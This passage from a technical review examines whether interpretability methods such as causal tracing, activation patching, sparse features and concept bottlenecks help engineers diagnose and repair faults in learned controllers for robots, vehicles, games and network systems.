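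The naming rule may also be too strict for the kind of neuron Cammarata has in mind. A neuron is named only if it matches a concept on a fixed list, so a neuron with one clear job that is not on the list remains unnamed. Häon and colleagues found recognisable words for many neurons in a related model because they looked at what each neuron promotes, not at when it is active. Nobody has yet repeated Cammarata's analysis on a robot model. If the result held there, engineers could edit neurons directly, without an autoencoder whose small errors can stop the robot.

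## Does locating a concept tell an engineer what to change?

If most neurons in a robot model had clear names, an engineer could look for the one that matches a failure. Researchers hope that localisation will let her find the right component, understand it, and change it to remove the failure without causing new ones. Success at one step does not guarantee success at the next. In CoinRun, for instance, researchers found a saw feature and confirmed that the network used it, but their edits only made the network play worse. The most direct tests of whether knowing where something is stored helps in changing it come from language models, in which researchers tried to locate a fact and then rewrite it.

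### Causal tracing and weight edits

Suppose a language model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". Causal tracing first adds random noise to the activations that represent "Space Needle", so the model no longer gives the right answer. It then copies the original activations back into one layer, or a few neighbouring ones, and measures how much of the lost probability returns:

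tracing effect = (p restored − p noised) / (p original − p noised)

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an original probability of 0.923 for this sentence and a probability of 0.001 after noise is added. If restoring one layer raised the probability to 0.4, the tracing effect would be 0.43, and that layer would seem to carry much of the fact.

On average, tracing pointed to feed-forward steps in the early and middle layers. The developers of ROME, a method for rewriting facts, chose to edit those layers for that reason. ROME changes the matrix W that produces a feed-forward step's output:

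W′ = W + abᵀ

If the step's activations are h, the edit adds (b·h)a to the output. ROME sets b so that b·h is large for the Space Needle and small for most other subjects. It sets a so that the addition makes the model give a new answer, such as "Paris".

Hase and colleagues checked whether this reasoning holds for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. They traced each fact, then tried to replace it with a false one by editing each of nine layers separately. If location mattered, the edits should have worked best in the layers where tracing had a large effect.

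Edits did not work better where the tracing effect was larger. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

Those two figures overstate the case a little. ROME's average score was above 96 per cent in every layer but the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, yet it added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edited model had to answer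 from the same noisy input that tracing uses, a task of little practical value.

Causal tracing may still correctly identify where the model carries a fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, though only some happen to. An edit in one layer can then override information that the model gathered in others.

### Tests since 2023

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) later got an even stronger result with attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention step. They repeated a study that had used probes to find 16 heads, out of 1,024, that seemed to encode truthfulness. The original study's edit adds a fixed vector to each head's output. Applying it to these 16 heads made the model's answers more truthful than applying it to 16 random heads did. Many researchers would have accepted that as good evidence that the chosen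 heads encode truthfulness.

Wang and Veitch then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. Edits to the 16 chosen heads now worked about as well as training all the heads together, but so did edits to random heads. They also edited 24 random heads one at a time, and five worked just as well alone, though none of the five had stood out in the probes.

This complicates using random units as a control. Researchers calculated the original edit from the same activations they had used to choose the heads, so it suited those heads better than others. To compare repair locations fairly, they would need to optimise an edit for each one. Random controls with ordinary activations are still useful for testing whether the network normally uses a component.

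Other evidence favours localisation. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) compared ways of choosing which components to train when removing or changing facts. Training the components that look up a fact produced edits that held up better when the question had a different format, were harder to reverse by retraining, and had fewer side effects. Hase and colleagues mainly measured whether an edit took effect, which may explain part of the disagreement, but they found the same lack of correlation when they tested paraphrases and related facts. The method of localisation probably matters too, since Guo and colleagues looked for a specific mechanism rather than for any layer that carried the information.

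How much of this applies to controllers depends on their design. In OpenVLA and similar robot models, each layer adds its results to the existing activations, as in GPT-J, so an edit in one layer could override another in the same way. In a small cruise controller, each layer's output replaces the previous layer's, and a later layer cannot recover information that an earlier one has discarded. A controller must also respond well to a range of situations, whereas a fact has one correct completion, so an edit that fixes one command can spoil later ones. None of the controller studies described so far repaired the same failure separately at many locations and compared the results with the localisation scores, as Hase and colleagues did for facts.

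### When other components take over

An ablation can give the wrong answer about a component if another one does the same job. Suppose a driving network brakes with strength

brake = min(1, a + b)

where units a and b both have an activation of 1 when an obstacle is near. If an engineer ablates a, the sum falls from 2 to 1 and the car still brakes fully. The same happens if she ablates only b. Testing one unit at a time, she would conclude that neither matters, yet ablating both removes the braking completely. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero would give each unit a score of 0.5, so attribution can reveal units that single ablations miss.

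The same arrangement can make a repair fail. If both units also respond to shadows, the car will brake for shadows, and correcting unit a alone will not stop it. The engineer may wrongly decide that unit a was not at fault. She could test the units in pairs, but a layer of 500 units has 124,750 pairs.

Sometimes the second component becomes active only after the first has gone. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this with a simple model:

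y = x + f(x, u)

Suppose the output is x + f, where x is the main unit and f is a backup. The main unit normally equals u, the strength of the obstacle signal. The backup is 0 if x = u and u otherwise. With u = 0.8, the output is normally 0.8 + 0. Ablating x makes it 0 + 0.8, which is the same total. Because the backup is always 0 in normal runs, a search for units that respond to obstacles would miss it.

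The rest of a language model can partly compensate when an attention head is removed. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, replaced the output of single heads with the same heads' output on unrelated text. They compared each head's direct contribution to the score of the correct next word with how far that score fell. If a head contributes 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3. They found this self-repair in models of many sizes, but it was rarely complete and varied a lot from word to word. In some cases the network overcompensated, and removing a useful head improved the prediction.

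Part of the effect comes from rescaling and needs no backup component. Language models rescale their activations to a standard size before the output. Suppose the correct word has a score of 6, a head supplies 0.5 of it, and removing the head shrinks the activations by 5 per cent. Rescaling then raises the remaining 5.5 to 5.5/0.95, or about 5.8, so the score falls by 0.2 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism may account for 30 per cent of self-repair. Robot models built from language models rescale in the same way, but the cruise controllers described earlier do not.

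Layers can also counteract each other without any intervention. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that neighbouring layers partly reverse each other's contributions in five of seven families of language model. The stronger the earlier layer's contribution was, the more strongly the next layer corrected it. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this correction helps explain why steering often needs extreme settings. If robot models behave the same way, when an engineer strengthens a feature in one layer, the next layer may remove part of the change.

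Further training can restore a concept that an engineer has removed from a network. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, ranked neurons by how strongly they responded to place names and deleted the top half. In one small language model, a combined accuracy score for recognising names of all kinds fell from 0.937 to 0.034, then rose to 0.915 after two passes through the training data. Other neurons now represented the concept, often in earlier layers and often ones that had previously responded to something similar.

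In a second model, deleting random neurons did more damage than deleting the same number of place-name neurons, so the highest-ranked neurons were not the most necessary. These results suggest that engineers who regularly update a controller should check for a removed fault again after every round of training.

### Concepts spread over many units

A concept may also have no single location to edit. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "Mary and John met, and John gave a book to". The model must identify the name that occurs only once, and it relies partly on whether that name came first or second. The researchers trained a direction in activation space so that copying the activations along it from one sentence to another would switch this position. They then counted how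 often the model gave the other name.

Copying along the best direction in one layer's output worked about 70 per cent of the time. Copying along a direction limited to a single attention head in that layer never worked. Using the two most important heads together worked less than 20 per cent of the time, and the full effect required all the heads. Earlier research had named those two heads as responsible for the position signal, but an engineer who edited only them would leave most of the signal in place.

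Units that carry a concept are often polysemantic, so editing all of them can also disrupt other concepts. Editing along a direction limits this disruption but introduces another problem.

### Interventions that open an unused pathway

An edit along a direction can change the output through a route that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network of three hidden units. Suppose it is a controller that should brake in proportion to the closing speed x:

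h = (x, 0, x)

brake = 2h₂ + h₃

The controller operates the brake through h₃. Unit h₁ also tracks the closing speed but has no connection to the brake. Unit h₂ could affect the brake but is always zero.

An engineer now takes a run with x = 1, where h is (1, 0, 1), and copies in activations from a run with x = 5, where h is (5, 0, 5). She copies only along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), an equal mix of h₁ and h₂. The two runs differ by 4 in h₁, and copying along this direction splits that difference equally, adding 2 to h₁ and 2 to h₂. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the brake output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for a closing speed of 5. She would conclude that the controller represents closing speed along this direction, although neither h₁ nor h₂ contributes to normal braking.

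Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2, using sentences like those about Mary and John. They trained a direction in a feed-forward step that earlier research had found unimportant for the task. Copying activations along this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7 per cent, but copying the whole step's activations increased it by 8 per cent. When they removed the part of the direction that had no connection to the output, the reduction shrank to 13.5 per cent. A direction in the layer's full output passed the same tests. All three reduced the preference by over 120 per cent, so the model now tended to prefer the other name.

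This could explain Hase's result. Makelov and colleagues showed that a ROME edit has roughly the same effect as intervening along one direction. When they removed the disconnected part of these directions, almost none of the effect remained. An edit can therefore succeed in a layer that does not store the fact.

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and regard these effects as facts about how networks represent information. Their best argument uses the same three-unit network. Everyone agrees that the network works through h₃, but h₃ fails the test that Makelov and colleagues propose. Part of the h₃ direction lies in combinations of h₂ and h₃ that cancel out at the output, and removing that part lowers the result of the intervention from 5 to 1.8. Wu and colleagues also point out that copying along the suspicious direction in GPT-2 changed the model's actual answer in only about 4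 per cent of cases, which they would count as finding nothing.

Both groups found the position signal in the layer's full output and almost none in the feed-forward step, but they disagree about what to call a direction that has an effect only under intervention. Such a direction works through a pathway the network does not normally use. That may be enough for an engineer who only wants to make a car brake harder, provided it works reliably, but it will mislead her if she wants to know why the car braked too late.

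Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose a simpler check that compares the effect of a trained direction with the effect of copying the whole state. They prove that the effects of perpendicular parts add up, at least approximately, to the effect of the whole. In the braking example, copying along the mixed direction adds 4 to the output, copying h₃ adds another 4, and copying along the remaining direction, (0.71, −0.71, 0), subtracts 4. The total is 4, which is the effect of copying all three units. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole if the other parts move the output the opposite way.

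Such excesses are common. On one benchmark, trained directions typically scored two to three times as high as copying the whole state. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the directions to match the network's own effect rather than to produce the largest possible one. Their check would have flagged the GPT-2 result, where the direction achieved 46.7 per cent and the whole step −8 per cent. It would have missed the braking example, where both effects are 4, so passing the check does not prove that the network uses the direction.

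### Using features to choose training data

Localisation can also guide changes to things other than weights. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (October 2026) uses internal features to redirect robots and to select training data. Each feature has three numbers, whereas a sparse autoencoder's feature has one, so it can represent something that varies in several ways, such as the gripper's position.

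In the steering test, a real robot was told to put one object in a basket while the researchers replaced a few features of the object's name with those of another object. With the three-number features, the robot went for the other object in all 60 trials and completed the task in 93.3 per cent of them, compared with 75 per cent for ordinary sparse features. This is precise control with only two or three features. However, the study does not report how well the robot did when the instruction simply named the other object, which is the obvious way to make the robot fetch it. For edits to what the robot saw, the ordinary features also carried over better to new conditions than the three-number features did.

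The data experiment comes closer to an engineer's problem. The researchers wanted to find which recordings had taught the robot model π0.5 to recover from a failed grasp. They labelled 81 moments of recovery and 25 successful grasps in their own robot's runs, and found a feature that was active in 56 of the recoveries and none of the successful grasps. They then searched about 75,000 training recordings for moments when this feature was strongly active, and found some in 6.5 per cent of them. They retrained the model so that it did not learn from the actions around those moments, which made up 1.38 per cent of the total.

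They tested recovery by closing the gripper by hand before a grasp and timing how long the robot took to reopen it. They compared using the feature to choose which data to exclude with four other ways of choosing a similar amount. The last two columns come from runs without a forced error.

| How the data to exclude were chosen | Time to reopen | Tasks completed | Time per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
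| Nothing excluded | 3.13 s | 90% | 12.13 s |
| At random | 4.34 s | 100% | 10.15 s |
| Difference between average activations | 5.01 s | 65% | 17.49 s |
| Similarity to labelled examples | 3.45 s | 100% | 12.82 s |
| Estimated influence on recovery | 5.74 s | 100% | 11.12 s |
| Recovery feature | 12.93 s | 100% | 11.79 s |

The times to reopen are averages of 15 trials. The paper's main text reports a larger increase, from 1.89 to 14.25 seconds, based on five trials. In both sets of results, using the feature to choose which data to exclude suppressed recovery far more than any alternative did, without harming ordinary performance.

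This is among the best evidence that a located feature can guide a useful decision, because the competing methods had the same budget and, apart from random choice, the same labelled examples. However, two of them also used the model's internal activations, and the influence method used gradients with respect to its weights, so random choice was the only competitor that did not look inside the model. A stronger method that also works without looking inside the model would have been to search the recordings for moments when the gripper closed and soon reopened without lifting anything. This might have found many of the same moments.

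The experiment removed recovery, which is a useful skill, rather than a fault. An engineer would more often want to strengthen recovery, perhaps by giving the selected recordings more weight in training, but the researchers did not try this. They also trained only one model for each method, so some of the differences in the table may be due to chance.

### What would a fair test of usefulness require?

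Engineers can easily mistake a successful repair for evidence that localisation helped. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) gave eight machine-learning researchers and engineers a tool that ranks CLIP's internal features by attribution and lets users weaken or strengthen them. The participants had to correct two known faults. A word written on an object changed how the network classified the object, and a person's gender changed the predicted job.

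All eight participants corrected both faults, mostly by switching features off. Some did so without identifying the fault or the feature responsible. Participants also warned that a change might have side effects and that correcting one image might not help with others. All of them worked with the attribution scores, so the study cannot show whether the scores made the corrections easier.

A fair test would give two teams the same failing controller, failed runs, simulator time and working hours. One team would use localisation to decide what to change. The other could collect more data, retrain the network or rewrite the code around it, but could not look inside the network. A third team could apply the first team's repair method to randomly chosen components, optimising the edit for each set of components, as Wang and Veitch did.

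The judges should test each team's controller on new runs and count how many meet the specification and how many fail where the original controller would have passed. Because removed concepts can return, the judges should repeat the count after the next round of training. The comparison would need to cover several kinds of fault, since localisation may help with a few damaged weights but not with missing training data.

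For TaxiNet, the baseline is the success rate that Fremont and colleagues reached by retraining the network without examining any of its units. Searching for the units that respond to shadows would be worthwhile if it led to a higher success rate, or to the same rate with fewer images or less simulator time.

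## Can a controller be built from named concepts instead?

Localisation searches a finished network for concepts. Engineers can instead choose the concepts first and build the network around them, so that some of its units have names from the start.

### A layer of named units

A concept bottleneck is a layer in which each unit stands for one named concept. One part of the network, g, estimates the concepts from the observation s. Another part, f, computes the action from those estimates and receives nothing else:

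action = f(g(s))

A cruise controller that works from the last few camera images could have three such units:

camera images → g → gap, closing speed, brake lights on → f → acceleration

*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) trains such controllers by trial and error with a loss in two parts:

L = L_RL + λL_C

The first part falls as the controller earns more reward. The second adds up the concept errors, and λ sets their weight. For a concept with a range of values, the error is the squared difference from the true value. For a yes-or-no concept, it is the negative logarithm of the unit's probability for the right answer. Suppose the network estimates a gap of 32 metres instead of 30 and a closing speed of 9 metres per second instead of 10, and gives a probability of 0.8 to "brake lights on" when they are on. Then L_C is 4 + 1 + 0.22 = 5.22, and with λ = 0.1 it adds about 0.52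 to the loss.

After training, an engineer can read the concepts at any moment of a run and overwrite them. Suppose that, when the brake lights are off, f has learned to brake at v²/(2(d − 10)), where d is the gap and v the closing speed. This is the steady braking that would bring the gap to 10 metres. In a failed run, the true gap was 30 metres and the closing speed 10 metres per second, but the car braked at only 1 metre per second squared. The engineer finds a gap of 60 metres in the concept layer. She overwrites it with 30 metres, and the braking rises to 2.5 metres per second squared, so the fault is in g. If the concepts had been right and the braking still too weak, she would have looked at f. Fremont and colleagues did the same with TaxiNet when they replaced its estimates with the true values.

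The concept layer can also help engineers sort failures into groups. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses it to find the kinds of input on which a network makes systematic errors.

### What do the labels cost?

The concept loss needs the true value of every concept at every training step. A simulator can supply some values, such as the gap, but for many concepts a person would have to label millions of images. In *LICORICE*, Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024) reduce this number by labelling only the most useful images. They run the current controller and keep a random sample of what it sees, since successive images are nearly identical. They then train several copies of g and request labels for the images on which the copies disagree most. If three of five copies predict "door closed" and two predict "door open", the disagreement is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. Once g has trained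 on the new labels, they freeze it, train f by trial and error, and start again with the improved controller. Repeating the process helps because an untrained controller never reaches many of the situations that a good one meets. With a single round, a controller trained to balance a pole on a cart earned only 53 per cent of the reference reward.

With all the rounds, this method came within about 1 per cent of a reference controller that received the true concepts, in five simple games and control tasks. Learning the concepts from images therefore reduced performance very little, though the comparison does not measure how much the controller lost by acting on those concepts alone. The method used 300 to 5,000 labels per task, while an earlier method needed between 1 and 15 million.

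Ye and colleagues also used GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024, for the labelling. The controllers earned 83 and 88 per cent of the reference reward in two grid-world tasks, but less than 25 per cent in the other three. In Boxing, where the concepts include exact positions on the screen, 82 per cent of GPT-4o's labels were wrong. Newer models would probably do better, but even a perfect labeller would need several images to identify some of the concepts in Pong.

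### A shortcut in Pong

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built controllers for nine Atari games with two concept layers. The first lists the objects on the screen with their positions, sizes and colours. The second uses fixed formulas to compute relations between them, such as distance and speed. A small network learns to choose actions from these values, and the researchers then convert it into a decision tree. For example, the tree for a skiing game steers right if the skier is more than 15 pixels from the left flag.

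In Pong, the tree compared the height of the controller's own paddle with the opponent's and largely ignored the ball. The game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, so the heights of that paddle and the ball are almost perfectly correlated (0.996). Saliency maps of ordinary deep networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible. But when the researchers made the opponent's paddle invisible while it kept playing, both the deep networks and the concept-based controllers fell to the level of random play. A missing paddle also makes the image unfamiliar, so the researchers tried another version in which the paddle stays visible but stops after returning the ball, and the results also cast doubt on the saliency maps.

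Both kinds of controller had learned the shortcut, and the tree made it visible and simple to fix. Delfosse and colleagues deleted the opponent from the list of objects and trained again. The new controller could play with the opponent's paddle hidden, and it scored 17.5 in the ordinary game, compared with 17.2 before.

The reward caused a second problem. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to a captive baby kangaroo, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so the controllers learned to do that instead. The researchers used the concepts to write an additional reward for moving towards the baby, and the retrained controller completed the level every time.

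### The price in performance

The table shows average scores from the same study. "Guided" controllers had concepts removed by hand and, in some games, additional rewards.

| Game | Concepts, unguided | Concepts, guided | Deep network | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 107 | 137 | 102 | 161 |
| Boxing | 97 | 69 | 90 | 4 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 29.6 |
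| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −8.3 |

Delfosse and colleagues conclude that using concepts does not reduce performance, but their comparison favours the concept-based controllers in three ways. First, these controllers read the objects from the game's memory, while the deep networks had to find them in the image. (In a separate test, neural versions of the controllers tolerated slightly inaccurate positions and missed objects in every game but Kangaroo.) Second, the large gain in Skiing came from an additional reward, which might have helped a deep network as well. Third, the deep networks were weak. The same design scored 13,297 in Kangaroo and 10,433 in Asterix with an older version of the games and different training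 settings, although the concept-based controllers were not tested on that version.

In Boxing, guidance lowered the score from 97 to 69. This was the only game in which the researchers had removed the objects' previous positions. They had also removed speed and velocity, so the controller could not tell how its opponent was moving. That probably explains much of the drop, although they did not test it.

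*Prism* (2026) added a concept layer to networks that play the board game Go and found no measurable loss. One version won every game against the program GnuGo. The researchers then replaced its moves with random ones whenever a particular concept was active. For a concept active in 15.4 per cent of positions, this lowered the win rate to 51.8 per cent. For the most common concept, active in 33 per cent, the win rate fell by only 9.4 points. These figures show in which positions good moves matter most, but random play in the same positions would hurt any network, so they do not show that the concept led the network to its moves. The paper also puts 51.8 per cent close to the level of a random player, so beating GnuGo was not a demanding test.

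### Leakage

A concept unit can match its label and still carry other information. Suppose the "brake lights on" unit outputs 0.95 on dry roads and 0.85 on wet ones. Both count as yes, and both add little to the concept loss (0.05 and 0.16). But training can make f map the lower value to gentler braking. The action then depends on the state of the road, which is not among the concepts. Researchers call this leakage. An engineer who overwrites the unit with 1 unknowingly removes the information about the road, and the car may brake too hard in the wet.

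The two-part loss encourages leakage because g lowers the first part whenever it passes on something useful, and a small λ keeps the penalty for this low. Freezing g before f trains, as Ye and colleagues do, removes that incentive but does not prevent every leak. If g happens to be less certain on wet roads, f can still learn from the difference. Rounding yes-or-no concepts to 0 or 1 prevents this, but it also hides real uncertainty from f. The fixed formulas of Delfosse and colleagues also allow little leakage, since training cannot change how they compute a distance.

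Some designs deliberately let through information beyond the named concepts. *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes "hard" controllers, which use only the concepts, from "soft" ones, which add some unlabelled units. Soft controllers can make up for a missing concept, but an engineer can no longer assume that the named units account for an action.

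Engineers can test for leakage by giving f the true concept values. If the controller then drives worse than with its own estimates, it must have relied on something in the estimates besides the concepts. In a related test, Ye and colleagues corrupted the concepts at random, which lowered the reward. The reward recovered as they replaced the corrupted concepts one by one with the true values, which suggests that f mostly used the concepts as labelled.

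### A landing network that checks its own features

Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, designed a network to be easy to inspect without naming its concepts in advance. The network finds the four corners of a runway in a camera image, and other software can use them to calculate the aircraft's position. European aviation guidance calls for monitoring such a network's internal representations as well as its inputs and outputs.

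The network is a vision transformer that computes 384 activations for each of 256 image patches. The researchers replaced its usual output layers with a very simple one. For each corner k, a learned list of weights wₖ gives every patch p a score, wₖ · zₚ, where zₚ holds the patch's activations. A standard function called softmax turns the scores into shares αₚₖ that add up to 1, and the estimated position is the average of the patch centres cₚ, weighted by those shares:

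position of corner k = Σₚ αₚₖcₚ

If two patches centred at 0.2 and 0.4 of the image's width receive shares of 0.75 and 0.25, the estimate is 0.25. This last step has only about 1,500 weights, too few to do much processing, so the information about the runway must already be in the patches' activations. For airports with parallel runways, the researchers paint a small coloured square in a corner of the image to indicate which runway to find.

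They then split the activations into 512 sparse features, using an older method that does the same job as a sparse autoencoder. To separate features of the runway from features of the picture's style, they used the fact that their images came from four sources, two simulators and two collections of satellite imagery. A feature that responds to runway markings should be about equally common in all four. For each feature, they calculated

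variation = standard deviation of its frequency across sources ÷ average frequency

A feature active in 10, 11, 9 and 10 per cent of patches has a variation of 0.07, while one active in 36, 2, 1 and 1 per cent has the same average but a variation of 1.5. They classed the half of the features with lower variation as task-relevant and the rest as style. In the examples they inspected, the task-relevant features responded to things like threshold markings and the edges of the tarmac.

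Valentin and colleagues estimate that 82 per cent of the output layer's reliance fell on task-relevant features. They call this "almost all" in the abstract, which somewhat overstates it. A version without pretraining had nearly the same share, 80 per cent, although its average error on new images was 7.4 pixels instead of 4.4. The share is therefore a poor guide to how well a network works. The researchers also calculated it from weights and activations, and leave ablating the features for future work. They point out that a clear-sky feature would count as task-relevant if all four sources had clear skies.

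The run-time check looks at which features are active in the patches that determined the estimate. It calculates

p = σ(b + Σⱼ βⱼaⱼ)

where aⱼ is 1 if feature j is active and 0 otherwise, and σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The constant b cannot be positive and the weights βⱼ cannot be negative, so an image starts out as unacceptable and each active feature can only help it. Suppose b is −3 and three features have weights of 2, 1.5 and 1. With all three active, p is 0.82. With only the first, it is 0.27, and a system with a threshold of 0.5 would discard the estimate.

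Training reduced most of the weights to zero and left 34 features, 78 per cent of them task-relevant. In tests, an image with the runway in view scored higher than one without it about 96 per cent of the time. The researchers made the images without the runway by cropping them so that all four of its corners lay outside the frame. Telling these two groups apart is much easier than making the distinction an engineer would need for TaxiNet's shadow. An image with a shadow across the runway still contains markings and edges, so it might well pass the check while the shadow misled the network.

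### Fitting concepts to a finished controller

Owners of existing controllers may not want to retrain them. In *Toward Trustworthy Learning-Enabled Systems with Concept-Based Explanations*, Patel, Han and colleagues (2024) fit a concept layer to a trained controller that chooses the picture quality for the next few seconds of streamed video. A fuller paper, *Agua* (Patel, Han and colleagues, 2025), also covers a controller that sets how fast a computer sends data and a network that detects attacks on servers.

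The method leaves the controller's weights unchanged. A language model proposes concepts, such as "volatile network throughput", from a survey of the field, and the engineer edits the list. The language model then describes each recorded input in words, and the similarity between the description and each concept becomes a label of low, medium or high. A small network learns to predict these labels from the controller's activations, and a linear layer learns to predict the controller's decision from the labels. Since that layer is linear, each concept's contribution to a decision is its weight times its value.

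The resulting explainer matched 98 per cent of the streaming controller's decisions, 94 per cent of the sending-rate controller's and all of the attack detector's in the cases tested. A decision tree over the raw inputs matched only about 22 per cent of the sending-rate controller's decisions.

The most useful example for redesign is that controller, Aurora, whose sending rate swung up and down even when the network was stable. During the drops, the explainer's main reason was repeatedly "rapidly increasing latency". Patel and colleagues concluded that Aurora had too little information about delays. They added the average delay as an input, lengthened its history from 10 to 15 steps and retrained it, after which the rate stayed steady near the network's capacity. This is a rare case in which a concept led to a change of architecture. But they changed two training settings at the same time,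 so the new inputs may not account for all of the improvement.

Researchers also used concepts to choose training data. In the 2024 paper, retraining the streaming controller on recordings in which "extreme network degradation" was prominent improved it on slow connections but made it slightly worse when the video buffer was running out. In the later paper, the researchers compared recordings from 2021 and 2024, found which concepts had become more common, and retrained on recordings with those concepts. This worked better than retraining on all the new recordings. A random selection of the same size would have shown whether the concepts mattered or whether a smaller set was just easier to learn from.

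The "operators" in these examples are hypothetical, and the researchers made the decisions themselves. The dissertation *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), which uses concept bottlenecks, calls for studies of whether these bottlenecks help real users.

Such an explainer is also weaker evidence than a true bottleneck, because the controller does not compute its decisions from the concepts. As Patel and colleagues acknowledge, the explainer could reach the same decision for a different reason. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, argue that simplifying a substitute model like this always makes it less faithful to the original. Overwriting a concept in the explainer changes its output but does not affect the controller.

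### When the failure is not on the list

Any method that fixes its concepts in advance can miss an important one. Niedermayer, Monschein and Waldhorst (2026), in *Measuring Concept Completeness for Explainability in AI-Driven Network Functions*, tried to measure this for the three systems in *Agua*. They found that only 9 to 13 per cent of the variation in each system's internal activations lies along the concepts' directions. Much of the rest may be irrelevant to the systems' decisions, so the low figure does not contradict the high agreement.

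The paper also reports a more favourable measure, on which the concepts fully cover the main components of the activations. Those components account for 58 to 76 per cent of the variation. This full coverage means little, because eight concept directions reduced to eight components will almost always span all eight, and eight random directions would have scored about the same.

Delfosse and colleagues note that the objects and distances they use as concepts cannot describe the maze in Ms. Pac-Man. The 2025 dissertation notes that most work on bottlenecks, including its own, assumes concepts that are easy to perceive. A concept such as "the car ahead is about to change lanes" is harder to label than "brake lights on", and may matter more.

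Defenders can reply that a bottleneck makes an incomplete list easier to notice. If f receives the correct concept values and the action is still wrong, either f is at fault or the list is missing a concept. The engineer can then add a concept and retrain.

TaxiNet shows the limits of that reply. It is in effect a concept bottleneck with two concepts, position and heading, and hand-written code in place of f. This structure let Fremont and colleagues trace the failures to its position and heading estimates, but not to the shadow, which was not one of the concepts. An engineer could now add "shadow present" as a third concept and have the plane slow down whenever it is active, but she would know to do so only because Fremont and colleagues had already found the shadow by other means.
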